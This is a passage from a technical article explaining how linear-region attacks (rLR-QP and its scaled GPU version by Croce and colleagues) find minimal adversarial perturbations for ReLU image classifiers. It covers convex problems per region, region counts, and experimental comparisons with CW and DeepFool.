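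The first two conditions are the usual requirements that the class changes (here to class $k$ alone) and that the pixel values are valid. The third is new and keeps the changed image inside the region, where the formula is correct. The attacker solves this problem for every wrong class and keeps the smallest $\delta$.

Each wrong class needs its own problem because an adversarial example has to satisfy the first condition for only one of them. The inputs that satisfy it for at least one class form a union of half-spaces, which is generally not convex. For a single class they form one half-space, so all the conditions are linear and the problem is convex. Any local minimum of a convex problem is global, so within the region the solver can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, as CW can.

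The norm determines the type of problem. For l2, the attacker can minimise $\sum_i \delta_i^2$, which is a quadratic program. For l-infinity, the attacker adds a variable $t$ and minimises it subject to $-t \le \delta_i \le t$ for every pixel, which is a linear program. For l1, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, the attacker uses a separate $t_i$ for each pixel and minimises $\sum_i t_i$, which is also a linear program. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, write out all three versions and note that they can be solved in polynomial time.

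For an MNIST classifier with 1,024 hidden units, each quadratic program has 784 variables. It has 1,024 inequalities for the region, 1,568 for the pixel limits and one for the change of class. With ten classes, searching one region requires solving nine of these programs.

Some of these problems have no solution, because class $c$ scores higher than class $k$ at every valid image in the region and no $\delta$ satisfies all the conditions. If the whole region already belongs to another class, the solver returns the point of the region closest to $x$, which lies on the region's border. The scores change continuously, so if another class scores strictly higher than $c$ at that point, the straight line back to $x$ must cross the decision boundary closer to $x$, in another region. Croce and Hein report that a region typically gives an adversarial example for at least one wrong class.

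### The four regions of the two-unit network

The two-unit network has one rival class and four regions, so a complete solution requires solving four small problems. The distances in the table are l2 distances from $(0,0)$.

| $x_1$ unit | $x_2$ unit | Region | Margin | Nearest adversarial example | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | $x_1 \ge -2,\ x_2 \le 0.5$ | $1 - 0.2x_1$ | $(5,\ 0)$ | 5 |
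| on | on | $x_1 \ge -2,\ x_2 \ge 0.5$ | $2.5 - 0.2x_1 - 3x_2$ | $(0.055,\ 0.830)$ | 0.83 |
| off | on | $x_1 \le -2,\ x_2 \ge 0.5$ | $2.9 - 3x_2$ | $(-2,\ 0.967)$ | 2.22 |
| off | off | $x_1 \le -2,\ x_2 \le 0.5$ | $1.4$ | none | none |

With the $x_1$ unit on and the $x_2$ unit off, the solution is the point that DeepFool finds. With both units on, the decision boundary is the line $0.2x_1 + 3x_2 = 2.5$. The nearest point on it lies inside the region, at a distance of $2.5/\sqrt{0.2^2 + 3^2} \approx 0.83$.

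With only the $x_2$ unit on, the margin reaches zero at $x_2 = 0.967$. The point on that line closest to the original input is $(0,\ 0.967)$, but it lies outside the region, where this margin formula does not apply. The solution must also satisfy $x_1 \le -2$, so it lies on the region's border, 2.22 from the original input. With both units off, the margin is 1.4 throughout the region, so the problem has no solution.

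The four regions cover the whole plane, so every adversarial example lies in at least one of them. The smallest of the four results, 0.83, is therefore the exact size of the minimal adversarial perturbation. The same procedure works for the l-infinity norm, where the results are 5, 0.78, 2 and none.

### Too many regions to solve

Any ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, which together cover the input space, so finding the smallest adversarial change in each region and taking the smallest overall would give the exact minimal adversarial perturbation. But real networks have far too many regions for this.

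With one hidden layer, each unit switches along a hyperplane, and the linear regions are the pieces into which these hyperplanes cut the input space. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gives the maximum number of regions for $m$ units and $d$ inputs as $\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{m}{j}$. The network reaches this maximum if the hyperplanes are in general position, meaning that there are no special coincidences such as two parallel hyperplanes. For two units and two inputs the sum is 4, as in the example. For 1,024 units and 784 pixels it is about $10^{308}$.

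The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. For example, a layer with one input and two units can compute $\max(0, 2x) - \max(0, 4x-2)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the layer folds the interval in half. A second copy of the layer folds the result again, giving four straight pieces. Ten copies give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ pieces from only 20 units, while a single hidden layer of 20 units could make at most 21. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a similar construction in which $L$ layers of $n$ units produce $n^L$ regions. A bound by Montúfar and colleagues shows that, with suitably chosen weights, each further layer of 1,024 units can multiply the number of regions of an MNIST network by at least $2^{240}$, or about $10^{72}$.

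These constructions use carefully chosen weights, and typical networks have fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick showed that for random weights, the average number of regions per unit of volume has an upper bound that doesn't grow exponentially with depth. They estimated that a network with $N$ units has at most about $N^d/d!$ regions on average when $N$ is much larger than $d$. They also trained small networks on MNIST and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count started near $N^2/2$, which is 1,800 for 60 units, and changed little during training.

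A complete search is still infeasible, because the number of pixels is in the exponent. For 5,120 units and 784 pixels, $N^d/d!$ is more than $10^{977}$. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that merely counting a network's regions is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer.

### Walking from region to region

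Most of these regions are too far from the original image to matter, so an attacker could try to reach the closer ones by following the decision boundary, which continues from one region into the next. In the two-unit network, the boundary runs straight up from $(5,0)$ to $(5,\ 0.5)$, slopes across to $(-2,\ 0.967)$ and then runs horizontally to the left. An attacker who followed it upwards from DeepFool's solution would enter the region where both units are on, which contains the nearest adversarial example.

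But nothing about the solution at $(5,0)$ suggests going that way. It doesn't touch the border of its region, and following the decision boundary in either direction at first increases the distance from the original input. The distance rises from 5 to 5.02 at the first bend before it falls to 0.83.

With hundreds of pixels, it is also hard to choose which region to try next. Croce and Hein observed that the solution usually lies where several of the region's inequalities hold with equality, so several units are exactly at the point of switching. If there are $k$ such units, up to $2^k$ regions meet there, one for each combination of on and off. With one such unit there is a single region to try next, but with 40 there can be about $10^{12}$. Croce and Hein added that even an attacker who could check them all might find only worse adversarial examples, and would then need another way to continue.

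Jordan and colleagues developed GeoCert, a different way to walk between regions that works on small networks. It starts in the region of the original image and repeatedly crosses the face nearest to the image among the uncrossed faces of the regions explored so far. Crossing a face normally switches just one unit, which determines the next region. In each new region, GeoCert computes the distance from the image to every face and to the decision boundary. It stops when the nearest uncrossed face is farther away than the nearest boundary point found so far. In the two-unit network, it would first cross the face at $x_2 = 0.5$ and find the boundary point at distance 0.83. The nearest remaining face is 2 away, so GeoCert could stop after two of the four regions, having proved that 0.83 is the minimum.

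*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) calls the same kind of move "polytope marching" and recommends it for finding the regions that inputs reach in practice without listing all $2^n$ patterns. Some switches don't lead to an actual region, because many patterns don't occur for any input.

GeoCert must explore every region that comes closer to the original image than the nearest adversarial example does, and it may have to solve one convex program per hidden unit in each region. Jordan and colleagues tested it on networks that only distinguished the digit 1 from the digit 7. For l2 distances, it took an average of 22 seconds per image on a network with 40 hidden units, but five minutes per image was not enough on a network with 60.

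*Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) introduced LayerCert, which reduces the work by exploring the regions of the first layer before subdividing them by the later layers. On a network with three layers of 20 units, GeoCert solved an average of 3,298 linear programs per image for l-infinity distances and took 212 seconds. The fastest version of LayerCert solved 613 in 23 seconds. With three layers of 50 units, every version of both methods hit a 30-minute limit on at least one image. The networks in Croce and Hein's main experiments had between 1,024 and 10,240 hidden units.

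## How does the first randomised attack choose regions, and what did it find?

rLR-QP, the attack that Croce and Hein published in 2018, draws random points, solves the convex problem in the region around each one and keeps the smallest adversarial change it finds. Like any other attack, it gives an upper bound on the minimal perturbation, whereas GeoCert and LayerCert explore regions until they can prove that no closer adversarial example remains. However, rLR-QP can handle networks with thousands of hidden units.

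### The starting point

The search must start from an adversarial example, which rLR-QP takes from DeepFool. DeepFool often converges to a point on the decision boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push it across. This makes the perturbation slightly longer than necessary.

Croce and Hein remove the overshoot with a binary search along the straight line from the original image to DeepFool's result. They test the midpoint, keep the half of the line on which the decision changes, and repeat. In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, the overshoot moves DeepFool's point from $(5,0)$ to $(5.1,\ 0)$, where the margin is $-0.02$, and the binary search brings it back to $(5,0)$.

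When DeepFool finds no adversarial example, rLR-QP instead searches the line from the original image to an all-black image. This works if the network puts the black image in a different class. In the experiments, rLR-QP returned a valid adversarial example for every test image.

The attack then solves the convex problem in the original image's own region, which sometimes contains the nearest adversarial example. The shorter of the two perturbations becomes the current best, and its length, $u$, sets the scale of the random search.

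### Exploration and local search

The search has three rounds, each with an exploration step and a local search step. For the exploration step, the attack keeps a pool of ten adversarial examples, which starts as ten copies of the current best. It draws ten random points around each example and solves the convex problem in each point's region. A solution shorter than the current best becomes the new best. A solution also replaces the longest one in the pool if it is shorter than that one and less than 1.5 times as long as the best. The attack does all this five times per round.

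The attack keeps a pool of solutions because a search around only the best one can get stuck. The nearby regions may offer no improvement even when an adversarial example much closer to the original image exists elsewhere. The attack covers a wider area around that image by also searching around somewhat worse solutions.

In the local search step, the attack draws ten more points, all centred on the current best solution. In both steps, the points lie at most $u$ from their centre in the first round, $u/2$ in the second and $u/3$ in the third. The search narrows further whenever a better solution reduces $u$.

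These settings limit how many regions the attack can check. With $n_1$ examples in the pool, $n_2$ points around each, $n_3$ repetitions of the exploration step and $n_4$ rounds, the maximum is

$$M = 1 + (n_1 n_3 + 1)\, n_2 n_4 = 1 + (10 \cdot 5 + 1) \cdot 10 \cdot 3 = 1{,}531.$$

The attack solves up to 1,531 regions: the original image's region, 1,500 from exploration and 30 from local search. The number can be lower because several points may fall in the same region, and the attack solves each region only once.

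Each region requires one quadratic program for every wrong class considered. For an MNIST network, checking all nine wrong classes takes up to 13,779 programs per image. On networks with five or ten hidden layers, Croce and Hein considered only the class of the starting point, which reduces the maximum to 1,531. With this restriction, rLR-QP can't find a closer adversarial example in a class other than the one DeepFool picked.

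### Which regions the random points reach

The attack selects the regions that random points fall in, so it favours regions of large volume. Croce and Hein consider this an advantage because a limited number of regions then covers as much of the input space as possible. But the nearest adversarial example may lie in a small region that no random point hits.

To choose each point, rLR-QP draws a random direction and, separately, a distance that is uniform between zero and the maximum, so half of the points lie within half the maximum distance. Points drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional ball would almost all lie near its surface. With 784 pixels, more than 99.9% of them would be in the outermost 1% of the radius, and the attack would hardly ever check regions close to its current solutions.

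In the two-unit network, the first random points lie within 5 of DeepFool's solution at $(5,0)$. About 37% of them have $x_2$ above 0.5, so they land in the region where both units are on. These points don't need to be near the nearest adversarial example, because the solver finds the best point in the region from any starting point there. One such point is enough to reduce the distance from 5 to 0.83, and the chance that ten random points all fall outside the region is about 1%.

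The odds are worse in the 784-pixel version of this example, where $x_2$ is still the only coordinate that leads to the nearby exit. A random direction has only a small component along $x_2$, so about one first-round point in 4,400 would land in the right region, and practically none in the later rounds. A complete run of rLR-QP would find the exit about 11% of the time. The chance for a random restart of PGD inside the ball of radius 1 was below $10^{-49}$. Much of the difference arises because PGD has to start within the allowed distance of the image, whereas rLR-QP can draw points far outside it and still find a solution close to the image.

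### Two small networks with known optima

To see how close rLR-QP comes to the true minimum, Croce and Hein trained two MNIST networks small enough for an exact method. One had a single hidden layer of 50 units and the other had two, of 50 and 15 units. The exact method, which Tjeng and Tedrake proposed in 2017, represents each unit's on-or-off state as a 0-or-1 variable and finds the minimal perturbation with a mixed-integer solver.

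The table compares four attacks on the first 50 test images. L-BFGS is the attack Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. Each figure is the l2 length of the attack's perturbation divided by the length of the minimal one, so 1 is the best possible value.

| Attack | One hidden layer: mean | One hidden layer: worst | Two hidden layers: mean | Two hidden layers: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rLR-QP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
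| CW | 1.027 | 1.455 | 1.069 | 1.452 |
| DeepFool | 1.123 | 1.606 | 1.143 | 1.595 |
| L-BFGS | 1.275 | 2.294 | 1.018 | 1.346 |

rLR-QP found the minimal perturbation for all 50 images on both networks. A layer of 50 units can have up to $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, activation patterns, so checking at most 1,531 regions was enough to find the best of a possibly enormous number. The ranking of the other attacks changed between the networks. L-BFGS was the worst of the four on the first and came second on the second, which makes it hard to trust any one of them on an unfamiliar network.

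rLR-QP took about two seconds per image on the first network and less than half a second on the second, while the exact method needed more than 1,000 seconds. This probably exaggerates the difference, since Croce and Hein used their own implementation of the exact method and warned that it might not be the most efficient one.

With no failures in 50 images, the true failure rate on such a network could still be as high as about 6%. The networks were also tiny, with 50 or 65 hidden units, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence of how often the same number of random points would find the best region in a network with 10,240 units.

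### Eighteen larger networks

No exact answer was available for the main experiment, so Croce and Hein compared rLR-QP with CW and DeepFool. They used networks with one, five and ten hidden layers of 1,024 units each, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They trained each combination of depth and data set once in the ordinary way and once adversarially, which gave 18 networks. For the adversarial training, half of each batch consisted of images perturbed by 100 steps of the l2 version of PGD.

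The comparison used the first 1,000 test images for the networks with one hidden layer, 700 for those with five and 500 for those with ten. CW ran with its original settings. The ratio in the next table is the length of CW's perturbation divided by the length of rLR-QP's, averaged over the images, so a ratio above 1 favours rLR-QP. The "smaller" columns give the share of images for which rLR-QP found the smaller perturbation.

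| Data set | Hidden layers | Ordinary training: ratio | Ordinary training: smaller | Adversarial training: ratio | Adversarial training: smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 1.029 | 94.4% | 1.066 | 83.3% |
| MNIST | 5 | 1.021 | 89.3% | 1.013 | 75.1% |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.989 | 47.8% | 0.997 | 67.7% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 1.064 | 91.0% | 1.065 | 94.5% |
| Traffic signs | 5 | 1.034 | 79.7% | 1.036 | 80.1% |
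| Traffic signs | 10 | 1.023 | 76.6% | 1.016 | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1.090 | 98.3% | 1.080 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 1.082 | 96.0% | 1.065 | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.073 | 86.4% | 1.079 | 86.4% |

rLR-QP did better on 16 of the 18 networks, by a mean ratio of between 1.3% and 9.0%. Both exceptions are MNIST networks with ten hidden layers. On the ordinarily trained one, CW was slightly better on average, and rLR-QP found the smaller perturbation for just under half of the images.

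On the adversarially trained network, CW found no adversarial example for 61 of the 500 images. The averages leave these images out, which favours CW. rLR-QP found the smaller perturbation for 67.7% of the other 439, and counting CW's failures as losses would raise rLR-QP's share to about 72% of all 500. rLR-QP's mean ratio is still below 1 because it did very badly on a few images. In the worst case, CW's perturbation was only 27% as long as rLR-QP's. Croce and Hein count this network in their favour and conclude that CW won on only one of the 18 networks. That seems reasonable, since an attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed.

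Both attacks made large errors on individual images that the averages don't show. On the ordinarily trained traffic-sign network with ten layers, CW's perturbation for one image was five times as long as rLR-QP's. On the adversarially trained MNIST network with one layer, this ratio ranged from 0.45 to 2.43, so each attack's perturbation was more than twice as long as the other's on at least one image.

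rLR-QP's advantage shrank with depth on MNIST and traffic signs, but much less on CIFAR-10. Deeper networks can have many more regions, and 1,531 of them may then be too few. The restriction to one wrong class, which applied only to the deeper networks, could have had the same effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

rLR-QP's advantage over DeepFool is larger but less informative, because rLR-QP starts from DeepFool's result and accepts only improvements. DeepFool's perturbations were on average 4.9% to 110.7% longer than rLR-QP's, depending on the network, and the two largest averages came from adversarially trained MNIST networks. On the one of these with a single hidden layer, DeepFool failed on 49 of 1,000 images, and its perturbation for another image was 26 times as long as rLR-QP's.

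Croce and Hein compared the lengths of adversarial perturbations and did not report robust accuracy. Their 2018 results show that CW often missed the nearest adversarial example, usually by a small margin. An average difference of a few per cent in length usually has little effect on robust accuracy, so the results don't show that anyone had seriously overestimated the robustness of these networks.

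### Running the search again on 79 hard images

The problem within each region is convex, but the search across regions can still get stuck because it draws its points around solutions it has already found. Croce and Hein examined this on the adversarially trained MNIST network with one hidden layer. They took the 79 images for which CW's perturbation was more than 5% shorter than rLR-QP's and ran rLR-QP on them again, starting from its own previous result. They repeated this until each image had been through seven runs.

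| After | Mean ratio to CW | Lowest ratio | Images on which rLR-QP beat CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool and binary search | 0.511 | 0.235 | 0 |
| Run 1 | 0.865 | 0.454 | 0 |
| Run 2 | 0.905 | 0.454 | 15 |
| Run 3 | 0.908 | 0.550 | 16 |
| Run 4 | 0.912 | 0.550 | 18 |
| Run 5 | 0.918 | 0.550 | 20 |
| Run 6 | 0.927 | 0.550 | 23 |
| Run 7 | 0.930 | 0.550 | 24 |

The binary search contributed almost nothing to these gains, raising the mean ratio only from 0.500 to 0.511. The first run of the random search closed most of the gap to CW, and the second closed part of the rest. After that, progress was slow on average, but single images sometimes improved suddenly. In the fifth run, one image's ratio rose by 45.7%, so its perturbation became about 31% shorter. The search had happened to hit a much better region that the earlier runs had missed.

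The lowest ratio, however, was 0.550 after both the third and seventh runs. For at least one image, four more runs and up to 6,124 more regions brought no visible improvement, although CW had found a perturbation little more than half as long. The search may have been trapped locally, or it may have been targeting the wrong class, because the repeated runs considered only the class of their starting point.

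After the extra runs, rLR-QP beat CW on 24 of the 79 images and lost on the other 55. The count of 24 favours rLR-QP because CW got no extra runs. Croce and Hein had also selected these images because rLR-QP did badly on them in the first run, so fresh random points were likely to bring some improvement.

They concluded that a longer search with more rounds could give better solutions. But repeating the attack isn't quite the same as adding rounds, because each new run starts again with the full radius $u$, while a fourth and fifth round would use $u/4$ and $u/5$. If escaping a trap requires points far from the current solution, extra rounds may help less than new runs.

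### Limits of the 2018 version

rLR-QP worked only on fully connected networks, although most image classifiers use convolutional layers. Croce and Hein wrote the attack in MATLAB and solved the quadratic programs with Gurobi, a commercial solver, on an ordinary processor without any parallel computation. The program also stored all of a region's inequalities as an explicit matrix, with one row per hidden unit and one column per pixel. For the largest MNIST networks that is about eight million numbers per region, and the matrix grows with both the network and the image.

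The attack also depended on DeepFool, which set the starting point of the random search and, on the deeper networks, the wrong class that the search considered. The distribution of the random points seems to have mattered less. When Croce and colleagues later compared random directions with a scheme that favours points towards the original image, the final distances on an ordinarily trained MNIST network were almost the same.

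Croce and Hein argued that defences which interfere with gradients should have less effect on rLR-QP, because it works with the geometry of the regions. There is good reason to expect this, since multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes neither the regions nor the points where two classes tie, so every quadratic program keeps the same solution. But the experiments left the claim largely untested, because none of the 18 networks used a defence known to mask gradients. The only defence was adversarial training with l2 perturbations, and the attacks on it used the same norm.

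## How was the attack scaled to networks with millions of neurons?

The 2018 attack stored all $Nd$ coefficients of a region's inequalities, where $N$ is the number of hidden units and $d$ is the number of pixel values. The largest network that Croce and colleagues attacked in 2019 classifies CIFAR-10 images and has 2,883,593 units, about 280 times as many as the largest one in 2018. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so a single region would need almost nine billion coefficients, or about 35 gigabytes in single precision.

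Croce and colleagues wanted to run the whole attack on a graphics processor (GPU), but it didn't have enough memory for such a list. Computing the coefficients would also take as much computation as running the network $d$ times. Leaving out the zeros saves little in a deep network, even a convolutional one, because units in the later layers depend on much of the image.

The scaled-up attack replaces the commercial solver with a custom one that doesn't need the full list of constraints. The new solver uses only the products of the constraints' coefficient matrix with certain vectors, which the network can compute in one pass.

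### The dual problem

Write $x$ for the original image and $z$ for a candidate adversarial example. The conditions for the linear region and for the change to class $k$ are all linear, so they fit into one system $Az \le b$. The row of $A$ for hidden unit $i$ is $-s_iV_i$, with $s_ia_i$ as its entry in $b$. The row for the change of class is $V_c - V_k$, with the entry $a_k - a_c$. The l2 problem in one region is then

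$$\min_{z \in [0,1]^d}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|z-x\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Az \le b.$$

The factor of one half doesn't change the solution. What makes this problem hard is that thousands or millions of inequalities all have to hold at once. The standard way round this is to drop them and charge for violations instead. Each inequality gets a multiplier $\mu_i \ge 0$, which acts as its price, and the cost becomes

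$$\mathcal{L}(z,\mu) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|z-x\|_2^2 + \mu^T(Az-b).$$

For fixed prices, the cheapest image is easy to find because each pixel has its own separate term, $\tfrac{1}{2}(z_i-x_i)^2 + (A^T\mu)_i z_i$. This is a parabola with its lowest point at $x_i - (A^T\mu)_i$. If that value lies outside the pixel range, the best valid choice is the nearer end of the range. So the cheapest image is

$$z(\mu) = \mathrm{clip}\left(x - A^T\mu\right),$$

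where the clip operation raises negative values to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1. Croce and colleagues introduce two further sets of multipliers for the pixel limits, but once these take their best values the result is the same clipped image.

The dual problem is to find the multipliers $\mu$ that maximise $q(\mu) = \mathcal{L}(z(\mu),\mu)$, the lowest value of the Lagrangian for a given $\mu$. If the original problem has a solution, the maximum of $q$ equals half the squared distance from the input to that solution, and $z(\mu)$ at the maximum is the nearest adversarial example in the region. Since $q$ is concave, every local maximum is also a global maximum, so the solver cannot get stuck at a lower one.

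Its gradient is $Az(\mu) - b$, which is just the list of violations. A basic solver therefore repeats the step

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \mu + \tfrac{1}{L}\left(Az(\mu) - b\right)\right).$$

The Lagrange multiplier in $\mu$ for a violated inequality increases, while the multiplier for an inequality that holds with slack decreases, but never below zero. The matrix $A$ appears only in the products $A^T\mu$ and $Az$.

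### When the solver can abandon a region

The dual also gives a lower bound on the distance long before the solver has finished. If $z$ satisfies all the inequalities, then $\mu^T(Az-b)$ is zero or negative, so

$$q(\mu) \le \mathcal{L}(z,\mu) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|z-x\|_2^2.$$

For any non-negative dual variables $\mu$, even far from optimal, $q(\mu)$ is a lower bound on half the squared distance to the nearest adversarial example in the region for that class. Let $u$ be the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation found so far. Once $q(\mu)$ reaches $\tfrac{1}{2}u^2$, no adversarial example in the region for that class can be closer than $u$, so the solver can stop.

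In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, again without pixel limits, suppose the attack has found the adversarial example at distance 0.83, so $\tfrac{1}{2}u^2$ is about 0.346. It then tries the region $x_1 \le -2,\ x_2 \ge 0.5$, whose best solution is 2.22 away. With a multiplier of 0.2 on the inequality $x_1 \le -2$ and zero on all the others, the Lagrangian is smallest at $(-0.2,\ 0)$, and the dual value is $0.02 + 0.2 \times 1.8 = 0.38$. This exceeds 0.346 and proves that every solution in the region is at least 0.87 away, so the solver can stop without finding the best one.

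The same test also works for regions that contain no adversarial example. With both units off, the margin is 1.4 everywhere, so the inequality for the change of class becomes $1.4 \le 0$. Giving it a multiplier $\mu$ yields a dual value of $1.4\mu$, which grows without limit and has passed 0.346 by $\mu = 0.25$.

In their paper, Croce and colleagues omit the factor of one half from the objective and describe the test as comparing the dual value with the distance. Their public code, *linear region attack* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019), instead compares the dual value with half the squared distance, as the derivation requires.

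### Multiplying by a matrix that nobody stores

Each row of $A$ for a hidden unit is, up to sign, the gradient of the value entering that unit. The product $Av$ therefore gives, up to sign, the rate at which each of these values changes as the image moves in the direction $v$. The program computes these entries for all layers in one forward pass by sending $v$ through the network in place of an image, with the biases removed and each unit fixed on or off according to the region's activation pattern.

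Computing the product $A^T\mu$ takes a backward pass, much like the one that computes gradients during training. The training pass starts from the loss at the output, while this one adds in a multiplier at each hidden unit and ends with one number per pixel of the image. Neural network libraries already implement both forward and backward passes. For a convolution, for example, the forward product is a convolution and the backward product is a transposed convolution.

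The solver stores the multipliers and a few other vectors but no matrix, so it needs little more memory than the network. In the code, each step computes one product of each kind. By default, the code checks 400 regions, considers every wrong class in each and allows 500 steps per problem. This means up to 1.8 million steps for one CIFAR-10 image, although many problems stop early. Croce and colleagues report a speedup of more than three orders of magnitude over the 2018 program. Part of this speedup comes from moving to a GPU.

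### Five hundred steps and a check

The new solver runs for at most 500 steps and returns a rough answer. It uses accelerated gradient ascent to make more progress in those steps, with step $k$ also adding $k/(k+3)$ of the previous change.

The program sets the step size automatically. The largest safe value is $1/L$, where $L$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A^TA$, and the program estimates $L$ by multiplying a vector by $A^TA$ twenty times and measuring how much it grows. This estimate can be too low but not too high, so the steps may be slightly too long. The released code includes a comment that the solver can diverge for this reason, with an unfinished sketch of a restart that uses a larger $L$.

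Speed also depends on the lengths of the rows of $A$, which typically increase in later layers. The longest rows limit the step size, so the multipliers of short rows change slowly. Dividing each inequality by the length of its row would fix this without changing which points satisfy it, but would require a separate pass for every unit. Croce and colleagues instead sample ten rows from each layer and divide all of the layer's inequalities by the average length of those rows. They describe this as coarse but much better than no rescaling.

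The attack gives extra weight to the inequality that requires the class to change, because a result that violates it is useless. The code computes the exact length of this inequality's row in the constraint matrix, then rescales the row to 75 times the usual length. The solver then responds thousands of times as strongly to a violation of this inequality as to an equal violation of any other, and usually satisfies it sooner.

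After 500 steps, $z(\mu)$ may still violate some inequalities, so the attack runs the network on it to check whether the decision has changed. If it hasn't, the attack moves further out along the line from $x$ through $z$, as long as the perturbation stays shorter than the current best. The code tests up to 101 points on this line, between 0.9 and 1.1 times the perturbation, and keeps the shortest perturbation that changes the decision. If 0.9 works, it searches the rest of the line back towards the original image.

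This final check prevents a poor solution from producing a false adversarial example, even if the point has drifted into another region. But the attack can miss an adversarial example inside a region it has visited, because 500 steps may not be enough to find it. Unlike CW, the original method guaranteed finding the best point in each region, but this guarantee holds only approximately in the scaled version.

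### Which layers the attack can handle

The forward and backward passes work for any piecewise affine network, including networks with the convolutions, skip connections and pooling layers described earlier. Batch normalisation is also affine after training, because it shifts and rescales values by fixed amounts. Leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, add one inequality each, as ordinary ReLU units do.

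Croce and colleagues had to alter the network with 2.9 million units slightly. Its first step subtracted each image's mean and divided by that image's standard deviation, and the division isn't an affine operation. They divided by 0.21 instead, roughly the average standard deviation over the training images. They report that the classifier performed as well as before, but the network they attacked was slightly different from the original.

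Unlike the paper, the public code does not cover max-pooling. It contains only a note that someone should add the inequalities, and the repository was last changed in August 2020, according to its catalogue entry, Ecosyste.ms' *linear-region-attack*. The MNIST networks in the paper have two max-pooling layers, so anyone who wants to repeat the attacks on them, which produced the most striking results, has to write those inequalities first.

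The method still needed a lot of computation after its memory use was reduced. When Croce and Hein tested their later attack FAB on a reduced version of ImageNet, they left out the linear-region attack because it hardly scaled to networks of that size.

### Starting from images of other classes

The new version starts from a real image of another class instead of DeepFool's result. It picks the few wrong classes that score highest on the original image. For each one, it finds the training image of that class closest to the original and checks that the network doesn't give it the original image's label. It then searches the straight line between the two images for the point nearest the original where the network's decision changes.

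This start is usually much farther away than DeepFool's, but it doesn't depend on whether another attack succeeds. It also makes the search less dependent on a single wrong class, which may have held back the 2018 attack on deep networks. The number of starting points and regions varied with the data set:

| Data set | Starting points | Regions per starting point | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 500 | 6 |
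| Traffic signs | 15 | 500 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 400 | 9 |

Solving the problem in the first region can already bring the attack much closer to the original image. Croce and colleagues show traffic-sign images in which the starting point on the decision boundary and the solver's first solution look quite different, although both lie in the same linear region. Some regions are evidently large, even though there are an enormous number of them, and solving one convex problem in a large region can replace many small steps.

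### A more local search

A point on the decision boundary probably has other boundary points nearby that are closer to the original image, and this is the idea behind the new sampling rule. The attack no longer keeps a pool of ten solutions or alternates between exploration and local search. It always draws the next point around the current best solution, $y$, at distance $u$ from $x$:

$$y_{\text{new}} = y + u\,t^{\gamma}\left(\sin\theta\; e + \cos\theta\; w\right).$$

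Here $e$ is the unit vector from $y$ towards $x$, $w$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $e$, and $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The angle $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and $\pi$ with probability $q$, which puts the new point on the side of $y$ facing the original image. Otherwise $\theta$ is negative and the point lies on the far side.

The parameter $\gamma$ controls how local the search is. The median of $t$ is 0.5, so the median step is $u/2^{\gamma}$, which is 1.6% of the current distance for $\gamma = 6$ and 0.2% for $\gamma = 9$. But the steps vary widely. With $\gamma = 6$, about one step in nine is longer than half the current distance, so the attack occasionally samples distant points without a separate exploration step.

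A more local search is less likely to escape a bad solution on any one draw. In the two-unit network, about 12% of the new points drawn from DeepFool's point at $(5,0)$ with $\gamma = 6$ would land in the region where both units are on, compared with 37% in the first round of the 2018 attack. With hundreds of draws, either rate is more than enough to reach that region in this small example.

All experiments used $q = 0.8$, so a fifth of the points lie on the far side, where every point is farther from the original image than $y$ is. These points can still help because the attack uses each point only to select a region, and that region may extend back towards the original image.

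Before solving a region, the attack compares its activation pattern with the stored patterns of the regions it has already checked, and skips the region if one matches. Each pattern takes one bit per unit, or only about 360 kilobytes for the largest network. The released code leaves out this comparison, so it may solve the same region more than once.

### How much do the sampling settings matter?

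Croce and colleagues varied $q$ and $\gamma$ on the ordinarily trained MNIST and traffic-sign networks and recorded the median, mean and largest perturbation during the search. They tried values of $q$ from 0.6 to 1.0 and the random directions of the 2018 attack. The final results were almost identical. Higher values of $q$ reached them somewhat faster, but at $q = 1.0$ the largest perturbation on MNIST was slightly larger, so they chose 0.8.

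They treat the 2018 directions as the case $q = 0.5$, since both sides are then equally likely. The two rules still differ considerably in high dimensions. In 784 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the line through the original image, with an average component along it of about 0.03, while the new rule gives an average of 0.64 for any $q$. Despite this, the two rules ended at nearly the same distances, which makes it more likely that direction matters little on these networks.

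Step length mattered more, at least on MNIST. Of the nine values of $\gamma$ from 1 to 9, 1 gave much worse results and 2 was clearly slower, while 3 to 9 did about equally well. With $\gamma = 1$, the median step is half the distance to the original image, which seems too far to find useful neighbouring regions. On the traffic-sign network, all nine values performed similarly, and about 15 regions were enough to come very close to the final result. Croce and colleagues conclude that this network was easier to attack.

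These tests support the paper's claim that the attack needs little tuning and that its results don't vary much with the random draws. But neither network was adversarially trained, so the tests can't show whether this also holds for networks that were.

### Is it really gradient-free?

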